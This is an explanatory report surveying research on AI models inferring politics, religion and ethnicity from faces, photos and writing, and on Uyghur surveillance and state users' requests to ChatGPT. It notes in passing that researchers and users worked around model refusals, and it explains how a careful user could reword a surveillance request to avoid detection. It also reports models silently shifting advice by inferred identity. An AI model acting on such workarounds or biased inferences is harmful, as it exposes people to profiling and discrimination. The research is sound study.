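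The experiment answers much of the earlier criticism. Eyeshadow, glasses, beards, clothes and camera height cannot have produced the 0.22, and neither skin colour nor traces of expression predicted politics among the white participants. The fall from 0.38 to 0.22 is what one would expect if such cues had produced part of the original result, although the much smaller sample probably lowered the figure too.

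The study's controls do not rule out an effect of head position. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, accept that the researchers went to great lengths to control grooming, posture and expression. The model relied mainly on the eyebrows and eyes, the bridge of the nose, the groove above the upper lip and the corners of the mouth. In the averaged pictures, liberals had smaller chins, and their noses and lips sat lower. Andrews and colleagues argue that a face looks like this when the head tips slightly forward. The researchers had told participants to keep the chin at a right angle to the body, but no equipment held it there. Andrews and colleagues recommend using a bite bar, which fixes the jaw in place.

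Kosinski and colleagues concede that head position may have contributed to the result, but they think its effect was small because it correlates with politics at only 0.10 even in ordinary photographs. That is nearly half of the 0.22 they reported, so the objection will remain until someone repeats the experiment with heads held still.

In 2021 Kosinski argued that the cause hardly matters for privacy, since people can't constantly manage the angle of their heads even if they know that it reveals their politics. This is fair for people who post selfies but less convincing for other pictures, because a habit of holding the phone low will not show up in a passport photograph or on a ceiling camera. The laboratory study is a better guide than the million profile pictures to whether a street camera could sort people by party, and it found a much weaker signal.

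### A pseudoscience and a warning

Physiognomy is the practice of judging character from appearance. It helped to justify slavery and forced sterilisation, and it lost most of its scientific following after the fall of Nazi Germany. Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, argue that machine learning has revived it and that lawmakers should abolish the new version. They define physiognomic AI as software that uses people's physical or behavioural characteristics to infer their character, abilities, future or "protected class status", or to rank them by such things. This includes programs that infer ethnicity from a face.

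Stark and Hutson claim that these systems predict no better than random number generators. Kosinski's results, though weak, contradict this for politics. Stark and Hutson also argue that sorting people by their bodies is unjust in principle. That argument doesn't depend on the error rate, and a more accurate program would make it more pressing.

In "Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence", Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson propose that American lawmakers declare physiognomic AI unfair and deceptive under consumer protection law, prohibit it under biometric privacy law, and ban it from places open to the public. They accept the criticism that their definition covers some common and seemingly harmless technologies. Read literally, it includes an assistant that tells a blind user that the man in a photograph looks East Asian.

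Kosinski presents the research as a warning. The 2021 study used open-source software that anyone could already download, and Kosinski says the purpose was to study an existing threat without building a new tool. Faces are harder to hide than other traces of a person's opinions, and a police officer can photograph someone without that person noticing. Kosinski and colleagues add that companies from start-ups to Xerox have filed patents for predicting personal traits from faces. The researchers agree that a correlation of 0.22 cannot establish what any one person believes, but they worry about large populations, where even crude estimates can make political advertising more effective.

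A warning of this kind can also help sell the technology. Andrews and colleagues describe a product, marketed to defence contractors, whose makers claim it can predict terrorism, paedophilia and bingo playing. Sellers of such tools gain from any published finding that faces reveal hidden traits, however weak the finding, and the people wrongly flagged suffer because the tools do not work. Still, both camps want government restrictions. Kosinski and colleagues ask for tighter rules on recording and processing facial images, and Stark and Hutson want a ban.

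### Rooms, objects and other clues

Kosinski cropped out the background because it would have helped the model. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can use the background. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student's room with nobody visible. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, recognised the Green Bay Packers logo on the wall and inferred that the student probably lived in Wisconsin.

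The researchers collected pictures that people had posted under pseudonyms on Reddit. Using only the picture and, when needed, web searches, they labeled each one with whatever they could reliably infer about the person who posted it. They then read that person's last 100 comments and dropped any label the comments contradicted. This left 554 labels for eight attributes: home location, where the picture was taken, sex, age, income, education, occupation and marital status.

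GPT-4V got 77.6% of the labels right overall, with 94.5% for sex and 46.3% for income. The best open-weight model scored 66.4%. Fewer than a tenth of the labels came from pictures that showed any part of a person, and GPT-4V still scored 76.4% when those labels were excluded. It took five minutes and $12 to do work that had taken the researchers about 40 hours. Some of the models had safeguards against such questions, but users could easily evade them at the time.

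The 77.6% figure covers only cases where a careful human had already found an answer. A photograph of a plain white kettle, for example, would have received no labels, so it could not have lowered the score. The marking was also lenient about places. GPT-4V was right about 87.0% of home locations if it only had to name the correct country, but 58.4% if it also had to match the city or state where the label gave one.

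Tömekçe and colleagues left out race for ethical reasons, and they had no labels for religion or politics. Their study bears on those traits only by analogy, since a model that recognises a football logo can probably recognise a campaign sign or a prayer rug. The scores are now out of date, because the models that did better on a general test of visual reasoning also did better on these pictures, and models have improved greatly at such reasoning since GPT-4V.

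A later audit included religion. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, had AI models invent more than 500 social media users, with posts and pictures. Six models then tried to infer 12 attributes of each user, first from the text alone and then from the text and pictures together. Two judge models scored each answer from 0 to 100 against the invented profile. The table shows the average for the six models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

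| Attribute | Text only | Text and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | 49 (37–55) | 53 (45–59) |
| Appearance | 4 (0–13) | 29 (19–34) |
| Sex | 19 (4–43) | 93 (77–100) |

The audit did not test for ethnicity or politics, and appearance was its closest attribute to ethnicity. Pictures made a large difference to how well the models inferred sex and appearance but little difference for religion, where two of the six models did slightly worse with pictures. The posts had apparently already revealed most of what could be inferred about religion. On a smaller set of profiles, 20 computer science students scored 30 for religion, while the four models compared with them scored between 42 and 55.

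The judges could give partial credit, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. The invented users are a bigger problem. An AI model wrote each profile and then supplied the clues, so the clues are likely to be ones that AI models associate with each religion, which should make them easy for another model to interpret. A real Methodist may post for years without ever showing a church, and we don't know how well the models in Li and colleagues' study would do on her account.

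### When the evidence is a stereotype

A model can also guess a person's religion when the photograph contains no evidence of it. In *VISBIAS*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used 700 photographs of people from Google Images, spread evenly across two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations, including nurses, firefighters and cooks. They asked vision-language models to choose each person's religion from Islam, Christianity, Hinduism and Buddhism, and a political leaning from four options. The options did not include "impossible to tell", which would often have been the right answer.

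OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to choose, and GPT-4V chose only after the researchers worked around its refusals. GPT-4V then labelled people Christian regardless of their ethnicity, while LLaVA, an open-weight model, assigned religion according to ethnicity. On politics, GPT-4V mostly picked the two "liberal" options, while LLaVA leaned towards the two "communitarian" ones. Because GPT-4V and LLaVA judged the same photographs, they can't both have been right about the politics of most of the people in them.

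Huang and colleagues did not know what the people in the photographs believed, so they measured how skewed the answers were, not how many were correct. GPT-4V's answer would often be correct in the United States because most people there are Christian, not because the photograph showed the person's religion.

LLaVA takes only a person's apparent ethnicity from the picture, then infers their religion from a generalisation about that group. This pattern is easier to mistake for insight because the answers change from face to face, and in a large crowd they might well beat chance, since ethnicity and religion are correlated. But a model that treats "Middle Eastern" as meaning "Muslim" will be wrong about every Lebanese Maronite, and its inference is ungrounded even when it happens to be true.

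The same pattern appeared when Huang and colleagues asked the models only to describe the photographs. The models used the word "Muslim" only for Middle Eastern people. Some of the women wore a hijab, which is good evidence that someone is Muslim, but a Middle Eastern face alone is not. The word counts don't show how often the models relied on each cue.

Huang and colleagues also tested the models without photographs of people. They gave the models a personal information form with five details filled in at random and asked them to complete the other fifteen. The models again linked particular religions to particular ethnic groups, for example Buddhism to Asian people.

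## Guessing politics and ethnicity from what people write

In the audit by Li and colleagues, models inferred religion from invented users' posts almost as well without pictures as with them. Real people leave years of writing online, much of which never mentions politics or ethnicity. But people who share a party or a background tend to share interests, opinions and turns of phrase, and a program can learn these patterns.

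### From Likes to comments

Early work of this kind used behaviour more than writing. Before the face studies, Kosinski worked with Stillwell and Graepel on Facebook Likes, the record of pages and posts a user has clicked to approve. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013) showed that harmless-looking preferences can reveal private facts. Other researchers used browsing histories and music playlists. As with the party predictions Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe, developers first had to train a program on people whose traits they already knew.

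Large language models removed that step. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, income, location and place of birth, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one of their examples, the writer mentions getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, the best of the nine, inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

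GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. The researchers wrote the labels themselves after reading the comments, and they picked forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The scores therefore cover only facts that a careful human could find, as in the photograph study by Tömekçe and colleagues. Staab and colleagues did not test ethnicity, religion or politics. The nearest attribute was place of birth, where GPT-4 scored 92.7% on only 41 labels.

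Removing identifying details from comments gave users little protection. When Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that strips out names, places and dates, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text that no longer names any place. Developers' safeguards also rarely blocked the guesses. Refusal rates ranged from zero to 10.7%, and many refusals at the upper end concerned comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off an unrelated filter.

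### Republicans and Democrats

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested political inference directly in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. Their first group was 1,776 self-described Republicans and 1,735 self-described Democrats from Debate.org, where two users argue for and against a proposition. The group had written 22,265 arguments on 23 topics, from religion to fashion.

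Reddit users don't state a party, so Lee and colleagues inferred it from two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. They counted a person as a supporter of the matching party if that person's comments in one of these forums had more upvotes than downvotes on average. They sampled about 2,000 such people and collected up to 100 recent comments by each from other forums. Most comments were very short, so they combined each person's comments in the same forum into one text.

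They then gave GPT-4o one text at a time, prompting it to answer either "Republican" or "Democratic" and to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

Lee and colleagues report the results as F1 scores. For each party, the score combines precision, the share of people given the party's label who really belong to it, with recall, the share of the party's members who get the label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

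They then average the scores for the two parties. Since the parties are about equal in size here, tossing a coin gives a precision and a recall of 0.5 for each, so it scores 0.5. Calling everybody a Republican would also be right half the time, but it would score only 0.33 because it identifies no Democrats. If a method makes the same share of errors on both parties, its F1 score equals the share of people it labels correctly.

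| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One text on a non-political topic | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| One person, from non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| One person, from political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

A single text is weak evidence of someone's politics. The scores for a whole person, which use only the texts where GPT-4o was most confident, are much better, especially on Reddit. A score of 0.799 means GPT-4o got the party right for about 80 people in 100. On the same kind of test, with two equal groups and nobody in between, guesses from Kosinski's million profile pictures would have been right for about 66 people in 100.

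Combining texts helps because clues are rare and GPT-4o's confidence ratings usually reflected whether it had one. If a comment is about a leaking tap, for example, a model can only guess its author's party. GPT-4o scored about 0.5, no better than chance, where its confidence rating was lowest, and above 0.8 where it was highest.

Suppose that someone has written 21 texts. Eighteen reveal nothing, so the model is right about each of them half the time, and three contain a clue that it reads correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority vote among all 21 texts finds the right party about 66% of the time, because the 18 coin tosses often outvote the three clues. A vote among the three informative texts alone is right

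0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%

of the time. The Reddit users had about 21 non-political texts each, and the method kept an average of 2.4 of them.

The 0.799 probably overstates how well the method works, because "non-political" was a loose category. GPT-4o had sorted the forums by their descriptions, and it counted r/MarchAgainstNazis, r/FOXNEWS and r/climateskeptics as non-political. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a second program to remove any text that resembled political writing, and repeated the test on half of the users. GPT-4o then scored 0.578 on single texts. A majority vote among each person's texts raised this only to 0.613, while using the most confident guesses raised it to 0.722. In another check, they divided the texts into five parts and scored each part separately. This gave only 0.689, probably because each person then had fewer texts to combine.

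Some topics revealed people's politics much more than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from posts about religion, almost as high as from posts about politics. Science (0.698) and health (0.687) came next, and sport, music, fashion and films were near the bottom. Topics tended to reveal more if their language resembled political language or if many of the same people also debated politics.

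GPT-4o was more confident about texts that contained certain words. Some were obviously political, such as "tax" and "abortion", but on Reddit they also included "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Democrats mentioned Taylor Swift far more than Republicans did. Both groups used "abortion" about equally often, so GPT-4o must have relied on what people said about it. A user who avoids political words may still reveal a lot about their politics through comments on other topics, such as complaints about electric cars.

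It is uncertain how far these results apply to other people. The prompt allowed only two answers, so the model would have assigned a party even to an independent, a non-voter or a Canadian. *Polarization by Default* (2026), a study of AI-curated feeds, instead instructed models to answer "unknown" when the evidence was thin. Everyone in the Reddit group had also been active and popular in a partisan forum, and such people may bring their politics into other conversations more than most people do. The Reddit labels are themselves inferences. Five of the researchers checked them by reading 50 comments from the partisan forums, and their judgments matched the labels 85% of the time on average. Debate.org's labels are more trustworthy because the users supplied them. The scores for Debate.org are lower, but there were also far fewer texts per user to combine.

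On the other hand, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. A small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 0.534 on single Reddit texts. But in the check that removed political-sounding writing, combining its most confident guesses gave 0.745, slightly higher than GPT-4o's score. A campaign targeting advertisements or a government scanning visa applicants' posts could run such a model on its own computers.

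The confidence ratings also suggest that a model can roughly distinguish texts that reveal someone's politics from texts that don't. An assistant should therefore be able to give a hedged answer, such as "nothing here indicates a party", if the prompt allows it.

### Ethnicity from a single post

Ethnicity is harder to study this way because few people state it on a forum. For *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had unusually good data: 10,000 posts from Twitter (now X) by 1,000 people who had given their race, ideology, religiosity and six other attributes in a survey. In a side experiment, they showed three models single posts and asked them to infer each of the author's attributes.

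GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the attribute. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered. It was right about race 79% of the time, no better than always answering "White", since 79% of the authors were White. Claude correctly labelled 96% of White authors, but 17% of Black authors, 22% of Hispanic authors and at most 3% of those in the smaller groups. It was right about ideology 35% of the time, against 31% for always answering "centre", and on party and religiosity it did no better than always giving the most common answer.

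Pagan and colleagues conclude that Claude was mostly exploiting base rates. They are right about the 79%, but Claude does seem to have picked up some information about race from the posts. It mislabeled White authors only 4% of the time, so it must have applied the label "Black" at a much higher rate to Black authors than to White ones. The posts averaged only 92 characters, and Claude saw them one at a time. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that Claude would have done better with everything a person had written, although nobody has shown that the gain would be as large for race as it was for party.

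Much simpler programs can also find traces of identity in text, though the traces in a single comment are faint. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted over a million Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained basic classifiers on them to detect gender, age under 25, residence in the United States and personality type. On average, the classifiers' F1 score was 0.232 higher than that of a program that always names the larger group. That program scores only 0.33 when the groups are equal in size, so the classifiers would have scored about 0.57, not far above a coin toss. Agarwalla and Sayer had also searched for the pairings of forum and trait that worked best. They did not test ethnicity, religion or politics.

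### Inference that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, somebody asked the program to infer a trait. An assistant may also respond to signs of a user's identity when the user has asked about something else, such as a headache or a job offer.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, looked for this using 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The people had stated their ethnicity, gender, age and religion for the dataset. Kearney and colleagues put each conversation before a new question, as if the same user had gone on to ask it, and recorded how two open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, responded.

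More than 500 questions covered whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what the law allows, whether the user qualified for a US government benefit, what starting salary to request, and the facts on politically charged subjects such as climate change. The questions were the same whatever the user's identity, and the answers should have been too. For the medical questions, a doctor had checked that the answers should not depend on identity.

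In some of the five areas, the answers differed significantly between Black and White users, and between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Chance alone would produce such differences on about 5% of them. The models' answers also varied with users' age, religion and region of birth.

Averaged over a whole area, however, the differences were small:

- **Salary:** Both models suggested less to non-White users than to White users, and less to older users than to younger ones. The largest gap was just over $400 a year.
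- **Medicine:** Both models tended to recommend a doctor more often to non-White users than to White users with the same symptoms, except for users of mixed ethnicity. They recommended one less often to older users.
- **Political facts:** Women and Hispanic users more often got the answer that American liberals favour, while Black users and older users more often got the conservative one.

For the yes-or-no questions, the average differences by ethnicity and gender were roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, the scale that Kearney and colleagues used. A shift of 0.1 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. With thousands of conversations, even tiny differences become statistically significant. Differences in opposite directions on separate questions also partly cancel out in the average. For medicine and law, the researchers chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where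 answers are easiest to change. Still, even a small bias could affect many people if millions ask for medical advice.

It is less clear that the models were inferring ethnicity. Some users may have stated their identity. Many conversations were about the user's values or a controversial topic, so groups may have differed in what they discussed as well as in how they wrote. Nearly all the Black users in the dataset came from Africa, so it is hard to distinguish a response to race from a response to, say, a question about Nigerian politics.

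In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put Kearney and colleagues' medical, legal and salary questions to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They signalled the user's race in four ways: giving a first name, placing an earlier conversation before the question, rewriting the question in African American English, or adding a note such as "User is a Black male".

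Names and earlier conversations made little or no average difference between Black and White users. Dialect and explicit notes often made a larger difference, but not always in the same direction. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least one signal clearly favoured Black users and at least one clearly favoured White users. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of signal on seven models and also found that the choice of signal could change which bias appeared. Kearney and colleagues' results are therefore poor evidence that models favour or disfavour a given group in general.

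Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to name the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. After an earlier conversation with a Black user, the models answered "Black" less than 2% of the time. For questions in African American English, GPT-5.2 did so 9.7% of the time. Another model, OLMo 2, never did, yet the dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. It may have responded to the wording without connecting it to race.

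In other cases, a model's inference does seem to affect its answers. The salary GPT-5.2 recommended differed by about $1,200 with the race it inferred from a prompt, but did not differ significantly with the race the researchers had meant the prompt to signal. A model may also infer more than it states. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a passing cue, such as a mention of the African American holiday Kwanzaa, can shift a model's later recommendations, and identifies a signal in the model's internal activity that tracks the shift.

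A model that refuses to name a trait may still act on it, or on something closely tied to it. In their main experiment, Pagan and colleagues asked the three models to pick the ten best posts out of each hundred, under six descriptions of "best". Even when the models saw only the text of the posts, all three under-selected Black authors, whose share of the chosen posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than their share of the rejected ones. Two of the three, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini, had mostly refused to guess anyone's race.

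Much of the effect arose because the models tended to select long posts about news and social issues, which some groups write more than others. Such posts made up 49% of what the over-65s wrote, but 15% of what the under-25s did. Once Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length and tone, the gap for Black authors remained statistically significant only for Claude. Telling the models each author's race and other traits outright changed the selections very little.

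It makes little difference to an author whose posts nobody sees whether the model inferred their race or only ranked their subjects low. But the distinction matters a good deal to a developer, because a rule against naming traits would prevent neither. The developer would have to compare how the model treats different groups. Pagan and colleagues knew people's groups from a survey, but most companies would have to ask their users for their race or infer it.

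## Identifying Uyghurs in China with cameras, databases and chatbots

Police forces in China have bought software that infers from people's faces whether they are Uyghur. At least one person who probably worked for the state has also asked a chatbot to help plan a system for tracking Uyghurs.

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language and live mainly in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China that is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. According to Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, the authorities began a campaign of mass detention and political indoctrination in late 2016, and credible estimates put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to one million. The government presents the campaign as a response to terrorism, separatism and extremism, and points to attacks such as the 2014 bombing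 of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital.

The UN human rights office concluded in an August 2022 assessment of Xinjiang that China had committed serious human rights violations against Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups, and that the scale of arbitrary detention might amount to crimes against humanity (OHCHR, 2022). It also found allegations of torture and forced medical treatment credible (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *UN report finds it 'reasonable to conclude' forced labour present in Xinjiang*, 2022). China opposed the assessment's release.

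### Cameras with an ethnicity label

Labelling a stranger as Uyghur requires a separate program from ordinary face recognition. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, explains that developers need thousands of pictures of Uyghur faces, which people must select by hand, probably over thousands of hours. A company is therefore unlikely to develop such a feature by accident. Healy works for IPVM, an American publication that covers the surveillance industry. Much of IPVM's evidence comes from manuals, patents and tenders that companies and public bodies had put online.

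Police demand encouraged companies to build the feature. In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security drafted a standard for face recognition that included the item "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur". The ministry never published that draft, but a similar standard from the same year lists "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming any group. These items are officially only "recommended", but a supplier of the standards told customers to treat them as mandatory.

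Some tenders named Uyghurs, including tenders for places far from Xinjiang. Yulin, a city in the far south, wanted cameras that could tell Uyghurs from Han, China's ethnic majority. Suqian, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, wanted to make the same distinction in pictures of passers-by.

*The New York Times* brought the practice to wide attention in April 2019. It reported that one city in central China had checked whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in a single month, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Authorities using facial recognition tech to track Uighur Muslims across China* (2019). Most of these scans were presumably of people who were not Uyghur. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought the technology since 2018, according to The China Project's *'Automated racism'* (2019).

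Chinese identity cards already state the holder's ethnicity, so an officer who stops someone can read it there. Cameras let the police pick people out before anyone asks for a card, and software can alert them automatically. Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, called this function of its police software "real-time Uyghur warnings". One Dahua document also mentions a category for "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations", but Healy could not find out how anyone was supposed to recognise such a person.

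In January 2018 Huawei tested whether its equipment could run face-recognition software from Megvii, which makes Face++, the program Kosinski used. Huawei's confidential report on the test lists a "Uyghur alarm" among the basic functions that passed. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (IPVM, 2020) describes the report, which IPVM found on Huawei's website.

| Company | What IPVM found | How the company responded |
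|---|---|---|
| Dahua | Police software with Uyghur warnings | Deleted a software kit that listed Uyghur recognition |
| Huawei | Report on the test of the "Uyghur alarm" | Called it "simply a test" with no real-world use, and deleted the report |
| Megvii | Supplied the software in that test | Said its products are not designed to target or label ethnic groups |
| Hikvision | Camera advertised as able to identify Uyghurs | Admitted offering minority recognition and said it had cancelled it |
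| Alibaba | Cloud service that could check whether a face is Uyghur | Admitted developing it |

Huawei's explanation fits the test report, which mentions no place where police used the alarm. It fits less well with a patent application that Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences filed later in 2018 for a system to sort passers-by into Han and Uyghur. Megvii applied for a similar patent in 2019 and noted that the system could connect to police face recognition. Patent applications do not prove that anyone built or sold a product, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that ethnic labelling was never a design goal. China's Foreign Ministry called IPVM's report "purely slander" and said that face recognition did not target any ethnic group, but the tenders that specify Uyghurs contradict this.

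The documents contain little about accuracy. Huawei recorded that the alarm passed but gave no error rate. Kingsoft, a cloud company, published a guide in which its software gave a confidence score of 48.7% on whether a sample face was Uyghur. That score is for one picture, so it doesn't measure how often the software is right. Where Uyghurs are a small share of the people scanned, most alarms are probably false.

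Police may not mind false alarms, because an officer can resolve one in a minute by looking at the person's identity card. The passer-by still gets stopped by the police. Vendors therefore have less reason to make the software accurate than if police had to rely on its label alone.

Ordinary face recognition can also reveal people's religion if the camera is at a place of worship. Hikvision, the largest maker of surveillance equipment, won a contract in Xinjiang's Moyu county that required a face-recognition camera at the entrance to each of 967 mosques. Such cameras can give the police a list of worshippers without any software that infers ethnicity or faith. Hikvision has said it doesn't control or know how its technology is used in Xinjiang, but Healy points out that under several of its contracts there, the company operates the systems itself for years.

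### The police database

The authorities in Xinjiang already know who is Uyghur, and they use records of behaviour to decide which Uyghurs to distrust. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) collects these records from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters, devices that detect nearby phones, and officials who visit people at home. CETC, a state-owned military contractor that also controls Hikvision, built the platform.

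Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with IJOP and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. Because they had no password and did not connect to the police servers, they could see many of the app's menus and instructions but not how the central system analysed its data.

Officials use the app to record details about people, such as their height, blood type, car, religious status and political affiliation. IJOP also sends them "investigative missions", instructions to look into a particular person or vehicle. Someone might come under suspicion for using too much electricity, staying abroad too long or often avoiding the front door. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and officials use it to record whether a person belongs to any of 36 "person types" that the authorities watch.

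Much of IJOP seems to run on simple rules. For example, if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, the system alerts an officer to investigate. Human Rights Watch found little sign in the app of the sophisticated threat-prediction system that the authorities advertised, though it could not rule out more advanced analysis on the central servers.

Some of the rules concern religion, such as those on donating to mosques or preaching the Quran without permission. Most do not mention ethnicity or religion, and IJOP collects data on everyone in Xinjiang. A ban on ethnic labels would therefore leave most of the system intact.

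In practice, however, the detentions fell disproportionately on Uyghurs. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people whom officials in part of Aksu prefecture detained after IJOP apparently flagged them. Human Rights Watch is confident that all of them are Uyghurs, although Uyghurs make up 80% of the population there. If officials had detained people without regard to ethnicity, roughly 400 of them would have belonged to other groups. The religious rules explain part of the difference. But people of every ethnicity travel and switch off their phones, so officials probably treated such behaviour as suspicious mainly when Uyghurs did it.

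### What happened to people who were flagged

At a checkpoint, officers could get an instruction from the app to collect information from someone, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately. Alim, a former resident, told Human Rights Watch that he set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week after the police released him from detention. The police said the list changed every day and advised him to stay away from public places. He later set off another alarm on the way back from a water park and then spent weeks at home.

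The Aksu spreadsheet lists the official reasons for sending people to the camps. Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, received it from an anonymous source and passed it to Human Rights Watch, which checked it in several ways. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 of the people named in it as close relatives.

Officials detained people for studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil, going to Turkey, repeatedly switching off a phone and, in one case, not paying rent on land. They considered some people untrustworthy only because they were born after 1980. They gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, but did not accuse any of these people of committing or planning violence. About four in five of these people were on the list because of a relative.

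One entry concerns a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T. IJOP flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The entry gives their length in seconds. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, Ms T's sister answered. The sister had since heard through an intermediary that Ms T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends, and she believed the work was forced.

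Chinese officials say their systems target criminals "with precision". The record of Ms T's calls was precise, but the error was in treating calls from her sister as a sign of danger, so more accurate data would not have protected her.

An official who had worked with IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that local quotas had also led officers to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people they thought lazy, and accuse them of extremism. The official said that officers later grew tired of the checks and could never have finished if they had taken every one seriously. When IJOP lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and clear him if he said yes. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a shortage of willing staff limited the system at least as much as its simple rules did.

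### What users asked ChatGPT to do

The cameras and IJOP were in use years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI later began publishing accounts of the users it had banned, which made it clearer what officials might want from an assistant.

The most relevant case is in OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025). A user who was probably connected to a government body asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people the police classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. The user did not define "high-risk" or ask ChatGPT to build anything. OpenAI banned the user but does not say whether ChatGPT had written the proposal first. OpenAI could not find out what technology the user had in mind or whether any government body had used such a system.

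Another user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan sites such as X, Facebook and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. OpenAI banned this user too, and again could not confirm that the tool was in use.

Two other banned users asked about people more directly. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and the other asked for the names of the people behind a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not identify the funders or organisers.

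Similar requests came before and after these. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (February 2025) described accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug social media monitoring tools and write sales pitches for them. The tools ran on other companies' models. OpenAI (June 2026) reported banning accounts that had asked for help designing such systems and whose prompts contained terms typical of China's public security system.

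OpenAI chose which cases to publish and could describe only users it had caught, so the reports do not show how common these requests are. OpenAI thinks the users in the October 2025 cases were acting individually and that their use did not amount to large-scale adoption by institutions. Other developers see different parts of the same activity. For example, OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to a group whose accounts OpenAI had shut down the year before.

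### Why a single conversation reveals so little

In the cases OpenAI describes, nobody asked ChatGPT whether a particular person was Uyghur. A model trained to refuse that question could still help with the proposal, the sales pitch and the code, and that help could contribute to labelling far more people than answering the question once would.

The travel-warning request was easy to recognise because it named the ethnic group and mentioned police records. A more careful user could have written "persons of interest" instead of "Uyghur-related", and the proposal might then have looked like routine work for a border agency or an airline's fraud team. A user who wants help debugging code doesn't have to say what it is for, and the code may match names against a list without showing how people got onto it.

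OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes such requests as a "gray zone", because the same prompt may be innocent or abusive depending on its context. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across exchanges. If an account asks for help with a database, a speech about "stability maintenance" and a report on dissidents in the same week, an investigator can learn more from the three requests together than from any one of them. A user's writing system and connection can also be clues, as in the June 2026 case, where the users wrote in the simplified characters common in mainland China and hid their location with a VPN.

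None of these clues is proof, since millions of people write in simplified Chinese and many use VPNs for ordinary reasons. Account-level detection also requires the developer to examine users' conversations, which is itself a form of surveillance. It often works too late, because the user may already have the proposal by the time investigators recognise a pattern.

Training models to refuse every request that mentions Uyghurs and the police together would mostly harm people with legitimate purposes, such as human rights researchers. Human Rights Watch had to sort a spreadsheet of Uyghur detainees by the reason for their detention, and IPVM had to interpret Chinese police tenders. A researcher might well use an assistant for either task, and the prompts would contain many of the same words as the banned user's.

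### What refusal can achieve against a state

A refusal may change little, as a case from February 2026 shows. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on what the police called "cyber special operations". These reports suggested that the police had gone ahead with the campaign without ChatGPT's help. They also described an effort to silence critics at home and abroad that used at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

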